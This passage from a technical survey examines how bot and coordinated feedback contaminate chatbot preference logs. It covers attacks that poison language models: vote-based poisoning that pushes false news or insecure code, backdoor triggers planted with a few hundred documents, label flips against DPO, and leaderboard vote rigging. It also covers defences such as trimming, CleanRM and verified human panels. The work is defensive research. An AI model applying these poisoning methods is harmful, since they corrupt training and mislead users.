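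Both findings make sense, because random flips shrink margins, so widening them helps, while a model trained on labels with an unknown pattern of errors is safer if it is less confident. But lower confidence doesn't remove a shared taste. At f = 0.1, the conservative loss reduces the margin of a response that wins 74% of logged comparisons from 1.05 to 0.81, and the bonus for tables from 0.10 to 0.08. Both shrink by about the same proportion, so a developer who lowers β to compensate gets nearly as many tables as before.

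Only two of the guarantees above, Mandal and colleagues' and Ni and Lai's, remain useful when a constant fraction of records comes from bots with a shared taste. Both limit the error but don't eliminate it. The flip-corrected loss and Im and Li's theorem depend on errors being random. R³M's bound still holds, but it is too loose to be much use to a developer.

### When bots outnumber people

Once at least half of the data is bad, no method can guarantee a single answer close to the truth. The bots could behave exactly like a second population of people with different tastes, and no one could tell from the log which population was real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that it is often still possible to do list-decodable learning, which means producing a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

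Suppose a developer uses each account's choices to estimate how long its user likes answers to be. People hold 30% of the accounts and prefer 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Agents based on one AI model hold 35% and prefer about 400 words, and agents based on another hold 35% and prefer about 600. The overall mean is 410 words and the median is near 400, so both are close to what the first group of agents prefers. A list-decodable method would return roughly 200, 400 and 600.

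The list can be short because each candidate needs enough support. If people hold at least a share α of the accounts, the developer can ignore any cluster smaller than α, which leaves at most 1/α separate clusters, or three when α = 0.3. Bots whose signals stay close to people's preferences can shift the correct candidate only a little, and bots whose signals are far from them form a separate cluster.

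Charikar and colleagues' algorithm fits a model to all the data under a constraint that keeps the loss low if every record is genuine. If the loss is high, the algorithm removes the records responsible. When estimating an average, the best candidate's error is at most about σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ is the spread of the good data. In the example this is 50/√0.3, or 91 words, which is less than the distance between the clusters. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how to make the best candidate more accurate.

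The method works less well when people disagree. If half the people prefer 100 words and half prefer 300, the human average is still 200, but the standard deviation rises to about 112 and the error limit to about 204 words. The candidate near 400 would then satisfy the guarantee, even though it describes what a group of agents prefers.

It also needs data with some structure. If the only question is whether people prefer A or B, the list is just "A" and "B", which the developer already knew. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee applies to convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck. It could therefore cover a reward model that adds up fixed features with learned weights, but not one in which the whole neural network is trained. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a related result for crowd workers, most of whom may be adversarial, but only for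 learning simple threshold rules.

The developer can't tell from the log which candidate describes people, so they have to choose using other information, such as a few judgements from verified people.

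## Coordinated accounts that push a chosen answer

An operator who controls many accounts may want a chatbot to do only one thing, such as recommend a certain brand of headphones. Unlike background bot noise, the false feedback in this targeted poisoning all favors the same answer to the same question. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also distinguish untargeted attacks, which degrade a model as a whole, from attacks with a specific goal.

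The harm that background noise does to overall quality depends on its share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a fraction ε, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss was roughly

C × ε^a

where C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. Under this rule, a fixed amount of corruption matters less as the dataset grows. A targeted attack can stay just as effective.

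### Fake profiles and fake visits

Recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots did. The references in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) list *Promoting Recommendations*, a 2002 paper by O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre about an attack on systems that recommend what similar users liked. In the simplest attacks of this kind, which *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) calls heuristic, the attacker creates fake users who resemble real ones but favour the product the attacker wants to promote. The system then recommends that product to real users who seem similar to the fake ones.

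Later attacks faked behaviour instead of ratings. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes fake co-visits, in which fake users visit pairs of items so that the site learns to associate them. Honest users do little to counteract this, because implicit feedback has no definite negatives. When they ignore an item, that doesn't count as a vote against it. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) likewise treats a missing interaction as unknown.

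Defenders learned to examine groups of accounts, as SBotMiner did with search bots. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that one kind of algorithmically designed fake user clicked on items of almost the same popularity as normal users did. Such users could still form clusters in the recommender's internal representation, so a defender who caught a few could inspect their neighbours. In 2007, Resnick and Sami proposed an "influence limiter", which instead restricts how much any one rater can change the recommendations.

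### Ordinary votes against a language model

A recommender scores existing items, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so users can vote only on what it has already written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, tested whether such votes can still teach the model something new. The attacker, like any other user, can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies. The developer later trains the model on everyone's votes.

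The team simulated the attack on two open 7-billion-parameter models and reported results mainly for one, Zephyr. They trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that learns directly from individual upvotes and downvotes. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without the poisoned records.

Larger amounts of poisoned data produced mixed results. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted after training on 2,000 records, 10% of them poisoned.

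| What the votes promoted | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| False financial news | 81% | model kept its earlier answers |
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, depending on the attack | model kept its earlier answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model with no preference would choose the false one half the time. Rates of 73% and 81% therefore show a clear preference for the false answer, while 51% and 53% are close to chance. The 51% is still a large increase, because the model chose the false statement about the animal only 5% of the time before the attack.

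The open-ended results better indicate what users would see, and most of them were much weaker. In a preliminary run with half of 10,000 records poisoned, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new claim that contradicts its knowledge.

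The attack was also weaker under DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. For the invented animal, Hillel and colleagues report 11% on multiple choice and 5% on open-ended questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 51%, and they don't make clear whether the 11% is a final rate or an increase. They also could not test the safeguards that commercial chatbots may use. The study shows that votes alone can change what a small model prefers, but not that the same number of votes would work on a deployed product.

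Its most worrying result for a developer may be that scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so someone who checked each new model only on standard benchmarks would have had no warning.

### When the number of records matters more than their share

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records, even when they added many more clean ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had found the same pattern in a different kind of attack. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made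 up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The pattern also held when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch languages.

These experiments concern hidden triggers, which ordinary text hardly ever contains, so clean data doesn't teach the model how to respond to them. A question in a preference log is different because honest users may also vote on it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most clean feedback still doesn't cancel the poisoned feedback because it is about unrelated matters.

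Theoretical results on preference poisoning appear to contradict this. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a complete set of behaviours on a model. That number depends on the size of the existing dataset, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe it as growing in proportion to that size.

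Yang, Xu and Lai's own analysis helps to explain how both findings can be right. They study an attacker who flips existing labels in DPO, using a simplified model that scores each answer by adding up weighted features. Suppose the developer started from the model the attacker wants and trained it on honest data. Training would push the model away from the attacker's goal with some total force G, which is the size of the gradient. To keep the model there, the flipped labels have to cancel that force. Each flip changes the force by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. The attacker therefore needs at least

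G / 2β

flips. Suppose 80 of 100 honest comparisons favour answer A over answer B, and the attacker wants a tie. If the answers differ by one unit in a single feature, G is 30β and each flip supplies β, so the attacker needs 30 flips. The general bound guarantees only that the number is at least 15.

Adding a million honest comparisons on unrelated questions leaves G unchanged, so 30 flips are still enough. Adding 900 comparisons between A and B, with the same split, raises the number of flips needed to 300. The number of records needed to attack one question therefore depends on how much honest feedback that question receives, while an attack on every question at once has to outweigh the whole log.

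Coordinated accounts usually add votes instead of changing other people's. If n honest people vote and a share p of them prefer A, their operator needs n(2p − 1) votes for B to force a tie. In the example with 100 honest comparisons, 80 of which favor A, that is 60 votes.

Agreement between the false votes matters as well as their number. Yang, Xu and Lai show that the combined force of K flips is at most

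B × √(K + cK(K − 1))

where B is the largest force of any single flip and c measures how closely the most similar flips align, from 0 to 1. At K = 100, the limit is 10B if the flips push in unrelated directions, and 100B if they can all push the same way. A hundred coordinated votes can therefore do as much to one preference as ten thousand unrelated errors. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for models that handle both images and text, where better-aligned poison needs a smaller share of the data to reverse a preference.

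### Contamination within a topic

The contamination fraction for a whole log hides this concentration. The relevant quantity is contamination within a topic, which is the share of the feedback on that topic that comes from automated or coordinated accounts:

ε_topic = coordinated records on the topic / all records on the topic

If the coordinated records all concern one topic, their share of that topic's records equals the overall ε divided by the topic's share of the log. In the table, an operator adds 100 votes for the wrong answer to a log of 10,000 honest records. Honest users who vote on the question prefer the right answer 80% of the time.

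| Honest votes on the question | ε for the whole log | ε within the topic | Logged votes for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| 50 | 1% | 67% | 27% |
| 167 | 1% | 37% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 2% | 78% |

The overall fraction is 1% in every row, but the wrong answer wins whenever fewer than about 167 honest people vote.

Even a popular question can attract few votes. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, an answer that 50,000 people read would receive about 50 hearts. An operator who adds 100 more would supply two-thirds of the total.

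Measuring ε within each topic is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as a topic. "Headphones" may be too broad to reveal an attack on one brand, while a narrower category may contain so few records that a bot detector's error rates make the estimate unreliable. The operator can also look for questions that the developer's categories don't separate from others.

### Why a guarantee for the whole log can miss one topic

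Many robust methods guarantee that average performance won't fall far. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer every time someone asks about a product that accounts for 0.1% of conversations. Its average accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a guarantee that allows a loss of one point still holds.

A guarantee on the model's parameters can have the same weakness. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose Trim-K, a defence that calculates how strongly flipping each pair's label could push the model, then removes the K pairs with the largest possible effect. This doesn't require knowing which labels are false. They prove that if an attack flips at most K labels, the trained parameters stay within a certain distance of those learned from clean data.

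That distance depends on how well the log covers each kind of preference. Suppose 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 100 unrelated questions, every pair has the same possible effect, and K is 100. The false labels and the trimming together can change the average force by only about 0.03β. But only 1% of the comparisons concern any one question, so little data constrains that preference, and the proven limit on the error in a single question's margin is at least 12 points. An answer that 80% of people prefer has a margin of only 1.39, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a complete reversal. Such a reversal could actually happen, since 100 flips are enough to change every label on one question. Adding regularisation, which penalises large parameters, tightens the limit but also biases what the model learns from honest feedback.

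Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a more general result for classifiers. If a dataset of n records has k separate groups and the classifier labels each group using only that group's records, some attack that adds at most n/k records will defeat it. The smallest group has at most n/k records, so the attacker can match each genuine record with a contradictory one. In a log of 10,000 records on 1,000 topics, ten added records would be enough for at least one topic.

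Language models don't keep topics completely separate, so honest feedback on one product may help protect another. Jagielski and colleagues saw some of this protection, as accuracy didn't fall to zero in any group they attacked. But when they attacked a film review classifier by adding twice as many false records as a group had genuine ones, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points in the worst-affected group and by less than one point elsewhere.

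Larger models may be more vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks generally did more damage to larger models, and *Fragile Giants* (2024) argues that this is because larger models memorise more and so treat small groups more independently.

Standard filters did little to help. On the film reviews, one filter removed 31% of the training data but only 45% of the poisoned records, and the damage to the worst group fell from 50.6 to 47.7 points. Another removed 13% of the poisoned records, and the damage increased slightly. When false records outnumber genuine ones in a group, a method that removes records that fit the model badly can delete the genuine ones, as happened with tables in the earlier trimming example.

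The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for how many poisoned records any defence could tolerate on a particular question. If the best possible learner needs at least n clean records to answer the question accurately, a training set of N records can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Suppose one record in 1,000 concerns a certain product, so a learner needs about 1,000 records to see one useful example. A log of 10,000 records could then tolerate roughly ten poisoned records on that product. The same log could tolerate roughly 100 on a question that needs only 100 records, so no single tolerance figure is right for the whole log.

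### Votes on public leaderboards

Public sites that rank AI models by votes have the same vulnerability. On Chatbot Arena, one such site, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote on them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million past votes, assuming that attackers could usually recognise the model they wanted to promote or demote.

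Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, although moving one from third to fourth took 3,125. The top model had appeared in 14,514 votes, and 557 votes against it were enough to drop it to second. That was 0.03% of all votes on the site but nearly 4% of the votes involving that model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's rank, and that existing defences were inadequate. Both studies were simulations, and in January 2025 the site's operators knew of no real attempts.

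The remedies in the first study aim to make manipulation expensive. They include requiring a login, limiting votes per account, adding CAPTCHAs and giving repeated prompts less weight. If an operator needs N actions and each account can perform m before attracting attention, the cost is roughly

(N / m) × price of an account + N × price of an action + set-up cost

The study also proposes a statistical test that flags accounts whose votes would be very unlikely from an ordinary user. Operators can evade it by voting in line with the public ranking whenever their chosen model isn't involved. The site could add small random errors to the ratings it publishes, so that accounts following them stand out, but this makes the ranking less accurate for everyone. No such test would stop an operator who hired enough real people.

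### Defences for a feedback log

The cost formula also shows why a developer should cap votes by topic as well as by account. With a limit of 50 votes per account, an operator needs two accounts to cast 100 votes on one topic. If each account is also limited to one vote per topic, the operator needs 100 accounts. The second limit has little effect on most honest users because they seldom vote repeatedly on the same topic, but it reduces the influence of enthusiasts who know a lot about it.

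Limiting each account to one vote also prevents exaggeration. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a single dishonest annotator can make some existing methods perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In its example, the annotator claims a strong preference about a feature that no annotator actually cares about. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that when annotators can control only which answer they favour, not how strongly, the usual training method comes close to a voting rule that gives them no reason to lie. The one-vote limit doesn't help against an operator with many accounts, because each account gets its own vote.

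A developer can protect rare topics by ignoring feedback on them until enough established accounts have voted. Until then, the model keeps its previous behaviour on those topics, which is a reasonable default, but it learns nothing from the few honest people who did vote. Reputation scores based on past votes can help decide which accounts are established, although a patient bot operator can earn a good reputation by voting honestly on everything except the target.

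Checks for coordinated voting work best against sudden attacks. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) suggests looking for sharp surges of positive feedback on niche claims, though it doesn't test the idea. If a topic normally gets five votes a week, 100 in one week are easy to notice, but news events also cause genuine surges. An operator who spreads those 100 votes over 20 weeks only doubles the usual number to ten. If votes arrive independently, a topic with no fake votes will reach ten in about 3% of weeks, so a developer who flags every topic that reaches ten would get around 320 false alarms a week across 10,000 such topics.

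Even a developer who knows how many records are poisoned may not be able to tell which ones. In one test in *TraceGuard* (2026), which studies training data with images and text, half of the records were poisoned. A filter given this proportion removed exactly half of the data but caught 51% of the poisoned records, about as many as random deletion would. TraceGuard's method also removed half and caught 92%. In another test, it caught every poisoned record but deleted a third of the clean data, and it can miss small sets of poisoned records entirely.

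Delaying the use of feedback gives honest votes time to accumulate. Suppose an operator casts 100 votes on a new question on its first day, and honest users cast five a day. The operator's share of the votes is 95% after one day but 40% after 30 days. A delay also lets the developer discard votes from accounts it has since banned. But it doesn't dilute an attack that continues at the same rate. It also conflicts with rapid training schedules like the one for Cursor's Composer, which can produce a new version every five hours.

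A developer can also train two reward models, one with a batch of feedback and one without it, and compare their scores. This measures changes in the model rather than account behavior, so it can detect an attack by accounts that seem normal. Scoring pairs of answers on every topic in the batch works better than using a random sample of prompts. If 100 of 10,100 records are poisoned, a random sample of 300 prompts will contain only about three on the attacked question. Someone can then inspect the largest changes in score, starting with topics where a few accounts supplied most of the votes.

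Models trained with and without a week's feedback will differ somewhat because of randomness in training, so the developer should train several of each and look for changes larger than the usual variation. To check for a slow attack, the developer can leave out all the feedback from a suspicious group of accounts, or all the recent feedback on one topic, because removing only one week's feedback leaves the false votes from every other week. In either case, a large change may reflect what honest users want, and the developer can't tell from the comparison which model is right.

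## Using a small set of verified human feedback

Verified feedback is a small set of judgements known to come from people, such as invited users who compare answers in a supervised session. A developer can use it when two reward models disagree and the log doesn't show which is right. Collecting enough of it to replace the log would cost too much, but a few hundred judgements can resolve questions that remain open after millions of logged reactions.

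### Why the log alone isn't enough

In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred response A, but it won only 48% of logged comparisons because a fifth of them came from bots that always chose B. The log would look the same if there were no bots and 48% of people preferred A. But in 100 comparisons verified as human, A should win about 60 in the first case and 48 in the second. A developer who picks the case whose figure is closer to the result will be wrong about one time in ten, or less than one time in 100 with 400 comparisons.

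*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes the extreme case in which fewer than half of the raters are reliable. An adversary can then create fake raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, so that a poor item may get a good item's ratings. The fake raters agree with one another as well as the reliable ones do, so the only way to tell which group to believe is to rate some items independently.

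Charikar and colleagues call this problem semi-verified learning. The developer has a large dataset, an unknown part of which is genuine, and a few records known to be genuine. If a list-decodable method has already narrowed the possibilities to m candidates, the number of verified records needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of m. In the earlier example, the candidates for people's preferred answer length were 200, 400 and 600 words, and preferences had a standard deviation of 50 words. The average of four verified people's preferences has a standard error of 25 words, so if the true average is 200, theirs would almost never be closer to 400.

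### Learning click noise from judged results

Search engines combined logs with trusted judgements well before chatbots did. In *A Noise-aware Click Model for Web Search* (2012), Chen, Wang and colleagues matched 16.18 million clicks to 474,185 documents that paid judges had rated for relevance. More than 28% of the clicks were on documents rated "bad" or "fair".

Their model assumes that each click happens in either a noise-free or a noisy context. In a noise-free context, a person who looks at a result clicks it with probability r if it is relevant, and never if it isn't. In a noisy context, the person clicks with probability b whatever the result. If n is the probability that the context is noisy, the click rate among people who look is

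(1 − n)r + nb

For example, if n is 0.3 and b is 0.2, a click rate of 0.41 implies that r is (0.41 − 0.06) / 0.7 = 0.5. This works like the affine correction, except that n varies between sessions.

In training, the model first uses the judged documents to learn how n depends on features such as the user's average dwell time, the clicks so far in the session and the time between queries. It then keeps that relationship fixed and estimates the relevance of unjudged results from the full log. The data covered 1.17 billion query sessions.

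Chen and colleagues added the noise estimate to two existing click models and tested the rankings on held-out judged queries. For the top result, nDCG rose from 0.651 to 0.738 with one model and from 0.609 to 0.700 with the other. The training and test labels came from the same judging system, so some of the gain may come from learning the judges' idea of relevance instead of the users'.

Judges and users can differ for good reasons. A judge reads the document, whereas a user decides from a short summary, and a query can have a meaning that the judge didn't think of. The judges also differed among themselves, with pairs agreeing about 70% of the time on a five-point scale and over 90% when the choice was only relevant or irrelevant.

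The study didn't separate bots from careless people. Its session features resemble those that once exposed crude bots, so the model might give some of those bots' clicks less weight. The model would do little about clicks from an AI agent whose sessions look ordinary.

### How much trusted rating the theory requires

Steinhardt and colleagues' method looks for groups of raters who agree. Two raters will seldom have rated the same items, so the method first fills in the missing ratings using patterns that many raters share. Reliable raters make up at least a fraction α of all raters and should roughly agree on which items are best, so they should form one large group. As in list-decodable learning, only a few groups can be that large. The person running the project rates a few random items and chooses the group that matches those ratings best.

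To find the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the true best, the numbers of ratings required are, up to constant factors,

from the project's manager: log(1/αβε) / (βε²)

from each rater: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

Neither number grows with the dataset, as long as raters and items grow together. But if half the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best 10% of items with an error of 0.1, the formulas give about 5,300 ratings from the manager and 800,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for raters is probably higher than necessary. The theory therefore explains why a little trusted data can help a lot, but developers can't use it to work out how much they need.

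Later work reached similar conclusions in other settings. *A Data Prism* (2017) shows that the number of verified answers needed for true-or-false questions can stay constant as the number of questions grows. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* shows that asking workers to compare items can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

A feedback log does not meet some of the assumptions behind these results. Steinhardt and colleagues assign items to raters at random, but users of a product choose what to react to. Their guarantee also covers only average quality, so it would still hold if a bot operator voted dishonestly on just one brand of headphones. It is easy, however, to copy their practice of having the manager rate items after everyone else has finished, so that nobody can adapt their ratings to match.

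### How CleanRM uses clean records

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply the idea to reward models. For each response, they define two error rates:

μ = the chance that the log shows a negative when the true preference is positive

ν = the chance that the log shows a positive when the true preference is negative

If a share p of people like a response, its rate of positive labels is

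(1 − μ − ν)p + ν

This is the affine formula again, but with error rates that can differ from one response to another. It can account for both silence and bots. In the earlier example of clarifying questions, ν is 0.005 because of the bots' copies, and μ is about 0.985 because people rarely copy questions they like. With these rates, the formula gives a preference of zero to a question that nobody likes, whereas ImplicitRM could give it 0.50.

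The log doesn't determine μ and ν, so CleanRM estimates them with the help of clean records:

1. A small neural network guesses μ and ν for each response in the log.
2. The method uses these guesses to convert each logged label r, which is 0 or 1, into a recovered preference, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
3. It compares the recovered preferences with the clean ones using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of points. Matching two records costs more if their preferences differ or their responses are unlike each other.
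4. It adjusts the network to reduce the total cost, and repeats.

A second stage trains the reward model. If ℓ(1) is the ordinary loss for a positive label and ℓ(0) the loss for a negative one, the corrected losses are

logged positive: [(1 − ν)ℓ(1) − μℓ(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)

logged negative: [(1 − μ)ℓ(0) − νℓ(1)] / (1 − μ − ν)

When μ and ν both equal f, these reduce to the flip-corrected loss described earlier. Like that loss, they are correct on average only if the error rates are right.

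The proof that CleanRM finds the right error rates needs two strong conditions. The sum of μ and ν must stay below 1 for every response, and every response in the log must have clean examples of both liked and disliked responses close to it. The proof also uses averages over many labels, while the algorithm matches single records, whose recovered preferences are never strictly between 0 and 1. If both rates are 0.1, for example, the recovered preferences are 1.125 and −0.125. They can match clean labels of 1 and 0 exactly only if the estimated error rates are zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

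Pan and colleagues tested it on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM. They kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped some labels in the rest, at rates that depended on another reward model's prediction for each response. The table shows R² on clean test data.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
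| Best method without clean data | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best other method with clean data | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing the error rates to vary accounts for much of the improvement. Clean data seems to matter less than one might expect, since the best competing method that used it barely beat the best method that didn't. The main comparison also omits a model trained only on the clean 5%, the obvious alternative for a developer who has paid for that data.

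A smaller clean set may be enough. On UltraFeedback, adding clean data stopped helping much after about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. With a fifth of the clean set and a noise rate of 20%, R² was still above 0.47. Chat models trained against the reward models also improved. For Qwen3-8B, the HarmBench safety score was 0.665 with the noisy reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with CleanRM.

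Real reactions would be a much harder test. In the copying example, 1 − μ − ν is only 0.0099, so the correction makes each copy count about 100 times as much, and an error of 0.001 in ν changes the estimated preference by about 0.10. Pan and colleagues' simulation also didn't include a group of bots that share a taste.

### How many judgements a developer needs

Checking a reward model takes less data than correcting one. The developer shows verified people pairs of answers and counts how often they prefer the answer that the model scores higher. To estimate this agreement rate to within a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of judgements required is

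1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true agreement rate. The developer doesn't know p, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest number.

| Margin of error | Judgements |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 |
| 5 points | 384 |
| 2.5 points | 1,537 |
| 1 point | 9,604 |

The number of judgements needed doesn't depend on the size of the log. But 384 judgements give only one estimate, for the sample as a whole, so a developer who wants an equally precise estimate for each of 20 topics needs 384 per topic, or 7,680 in all. Spreading 384 judgements across the 20 topics leaves about 19 for each, with a margin of error of 22 points within each topic.

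The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but several judgements from the same person aren't. If each person judges ten pairs and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 730.

If 80% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, even a perfect reward model can agree with only 80% of judgements. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of whether the model predicts the right win rates, because random bots pull those towards 50% without changing which answer ranks higher. To check the win rates, the developer can take pairs in which the model predicts 80% and count how often verified people choose the predicted winner. With 384 judgements, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

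A small shared bias is hard to detect this way. In the earlier example, AI agents raised the win rate of answers with tables from 50% to 52.5%. A developer would need about 3,100 verified comparisons of such answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Comparing two reward models, such as one trained with a suspicious batch of feedback and one trained without it, takes fewer human labels. Only pairs on which the models disagree help show which is better, so the developer should show people only those pairs. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs, a random sample of 384 contains only about 38 useful ones.

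### Raters who ask a chatbot

People paid to judge answers may have an AI do it for them. Estimates of how often paid raters and survey participants use AI vary as widely as estimates of bot traffic, and these studies also counted different things.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and also worked on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. They matched these people's ChatGPT histories to 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

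Other studies relied on signs of AI use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes and pasting during a survey of 250 people in summer 2025. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the use of a detector built by Prolific to test 13 recruitment companies. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used questions that people and AI agents tend to answer differently.

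| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | submissions with ChatGPT's help, Prolific | 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | workers who had ever used it for a submission | 68% |
| Xu and Malkin | participants with an AI-assisted written answer, Prolific | under 10% |
| Xu and Malkin | the same, Amazon Mechanical Turk | over 80% |
| Retraction Watch | responses flagged as automated, 12 companies | under 1% |
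| Retraction Watch | the same, Amazon Mechanical Turk | about 16% |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* | participants who failed AI tests, seven platforms | 6% to 41% |

The same people produced both the 1% and the 68% because many had used ChatGPT once or twice but few used it often. This also helps explain the much-quoted 34% figure cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026). That figure is the share of participants on one platform who said they had used AI for open-ended questions, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote a third of the answers.

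Each figure has weaknesses. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, although most of the workers also used other AI services. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm which answers AI had written. Prolific paid for the 13-company test, and outside researchers can't examine its detector. In the seven-platform study, 2.4% of people tested in person also failed. Correcting for these false positives would lower the range to 4–40% if the tests caught every agent, but inattentive people online may fail more often than people in a supervised room. The choice of platform clearly matters, and Mechanical Turk looks unsuitable for verified feedback.

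Participants can use AI to answer comparisons, even though these involve no writing. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written answers doesn't check. More than half involved opinions, preferences or other personal responses. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

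If AI makes 1% of the judgements, it can lower a 60% preference by at most 0.6 points, to 59.4%, which is a much smaller change than the sampling error. The danger is greater with a small panel because a few workers can account for most of the AI use; 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. If eight people split 384 judgements equally and one of them passes every task to a chatbot, 12.5% of the "verified" set comes from the chatbot.

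Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants Xu and Malkin asked appeared to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* suggests a more promising approach for comparisons, looking for patterns across all of a person's answers. A developer could run popular AI models on the same pairs and look for raters whose choices match one model's unusually often. Supervised sessions are safer but cost more.

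### Panels unlike the users, and topics they never reach

Feedback from verified humans can still bias the reward model if those humans don't represent the product's users. Suppose 45% of users prefer longer answers, but 60% of a paid panel do. If the developer gives the panel's judgements to CleanRM as clean data, the method will treat the difference as errors in the log and correct the reward model towards the panel's preferences, even if the log contains no bots.

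Matching a respondent's name to a real person is poor evidence that the answers are honest. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* compared three ways of screening 11,114 people who had signed up for online surveys. About 82% passed trap questions, 52% passed a commercial screening system and 36% matched a record in a voter file. The trap questions nearly eliminated yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with everything, but voter-file matching made it worse.

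Anyone can join an opt-in panel and take as many surveys as they like for a small reward, which attracts people who don't read the questions. Random selection keeps most of them out because they can't volunteer. A developer can likewise invite randomly chosen users to compare answers to their own recent prompts. Frequent users will probably accept more often, so the developer should weight the results by usage to keep them from being overrepresented.

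Rare topics are harder to cover. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the log, there is a 68% chance that a random sample of 384 records contains nothing about it. Chen and colleagues' judges had rated results for about a quarter of the queries searched more than 10,000 times in the training data, but for only one in 91,000 of those searched one to three times. CleanRM requires clean examples close to every response, and most rare topics would not have them.

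Choosing topics deliberately works better than sampling them at random. In the earlier example of targeted poisoning, 80% of people preferred the right answer to a question, but false votes reduced its logged share to 27%. If the developer asks ten verified people and at least six choose that answer, the 27% is probably wrong. This test is wrong about 3% of the time, whether the true share is 80% or 27%. However, it is hard to know which question to ask about.

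### Why A/B tests inherit the contamination

Randomly assigning users in an A/B test makes the two groups alike, but it also puts bots in both groups and doesn't change what the test measures, so the test isn't an independent check.

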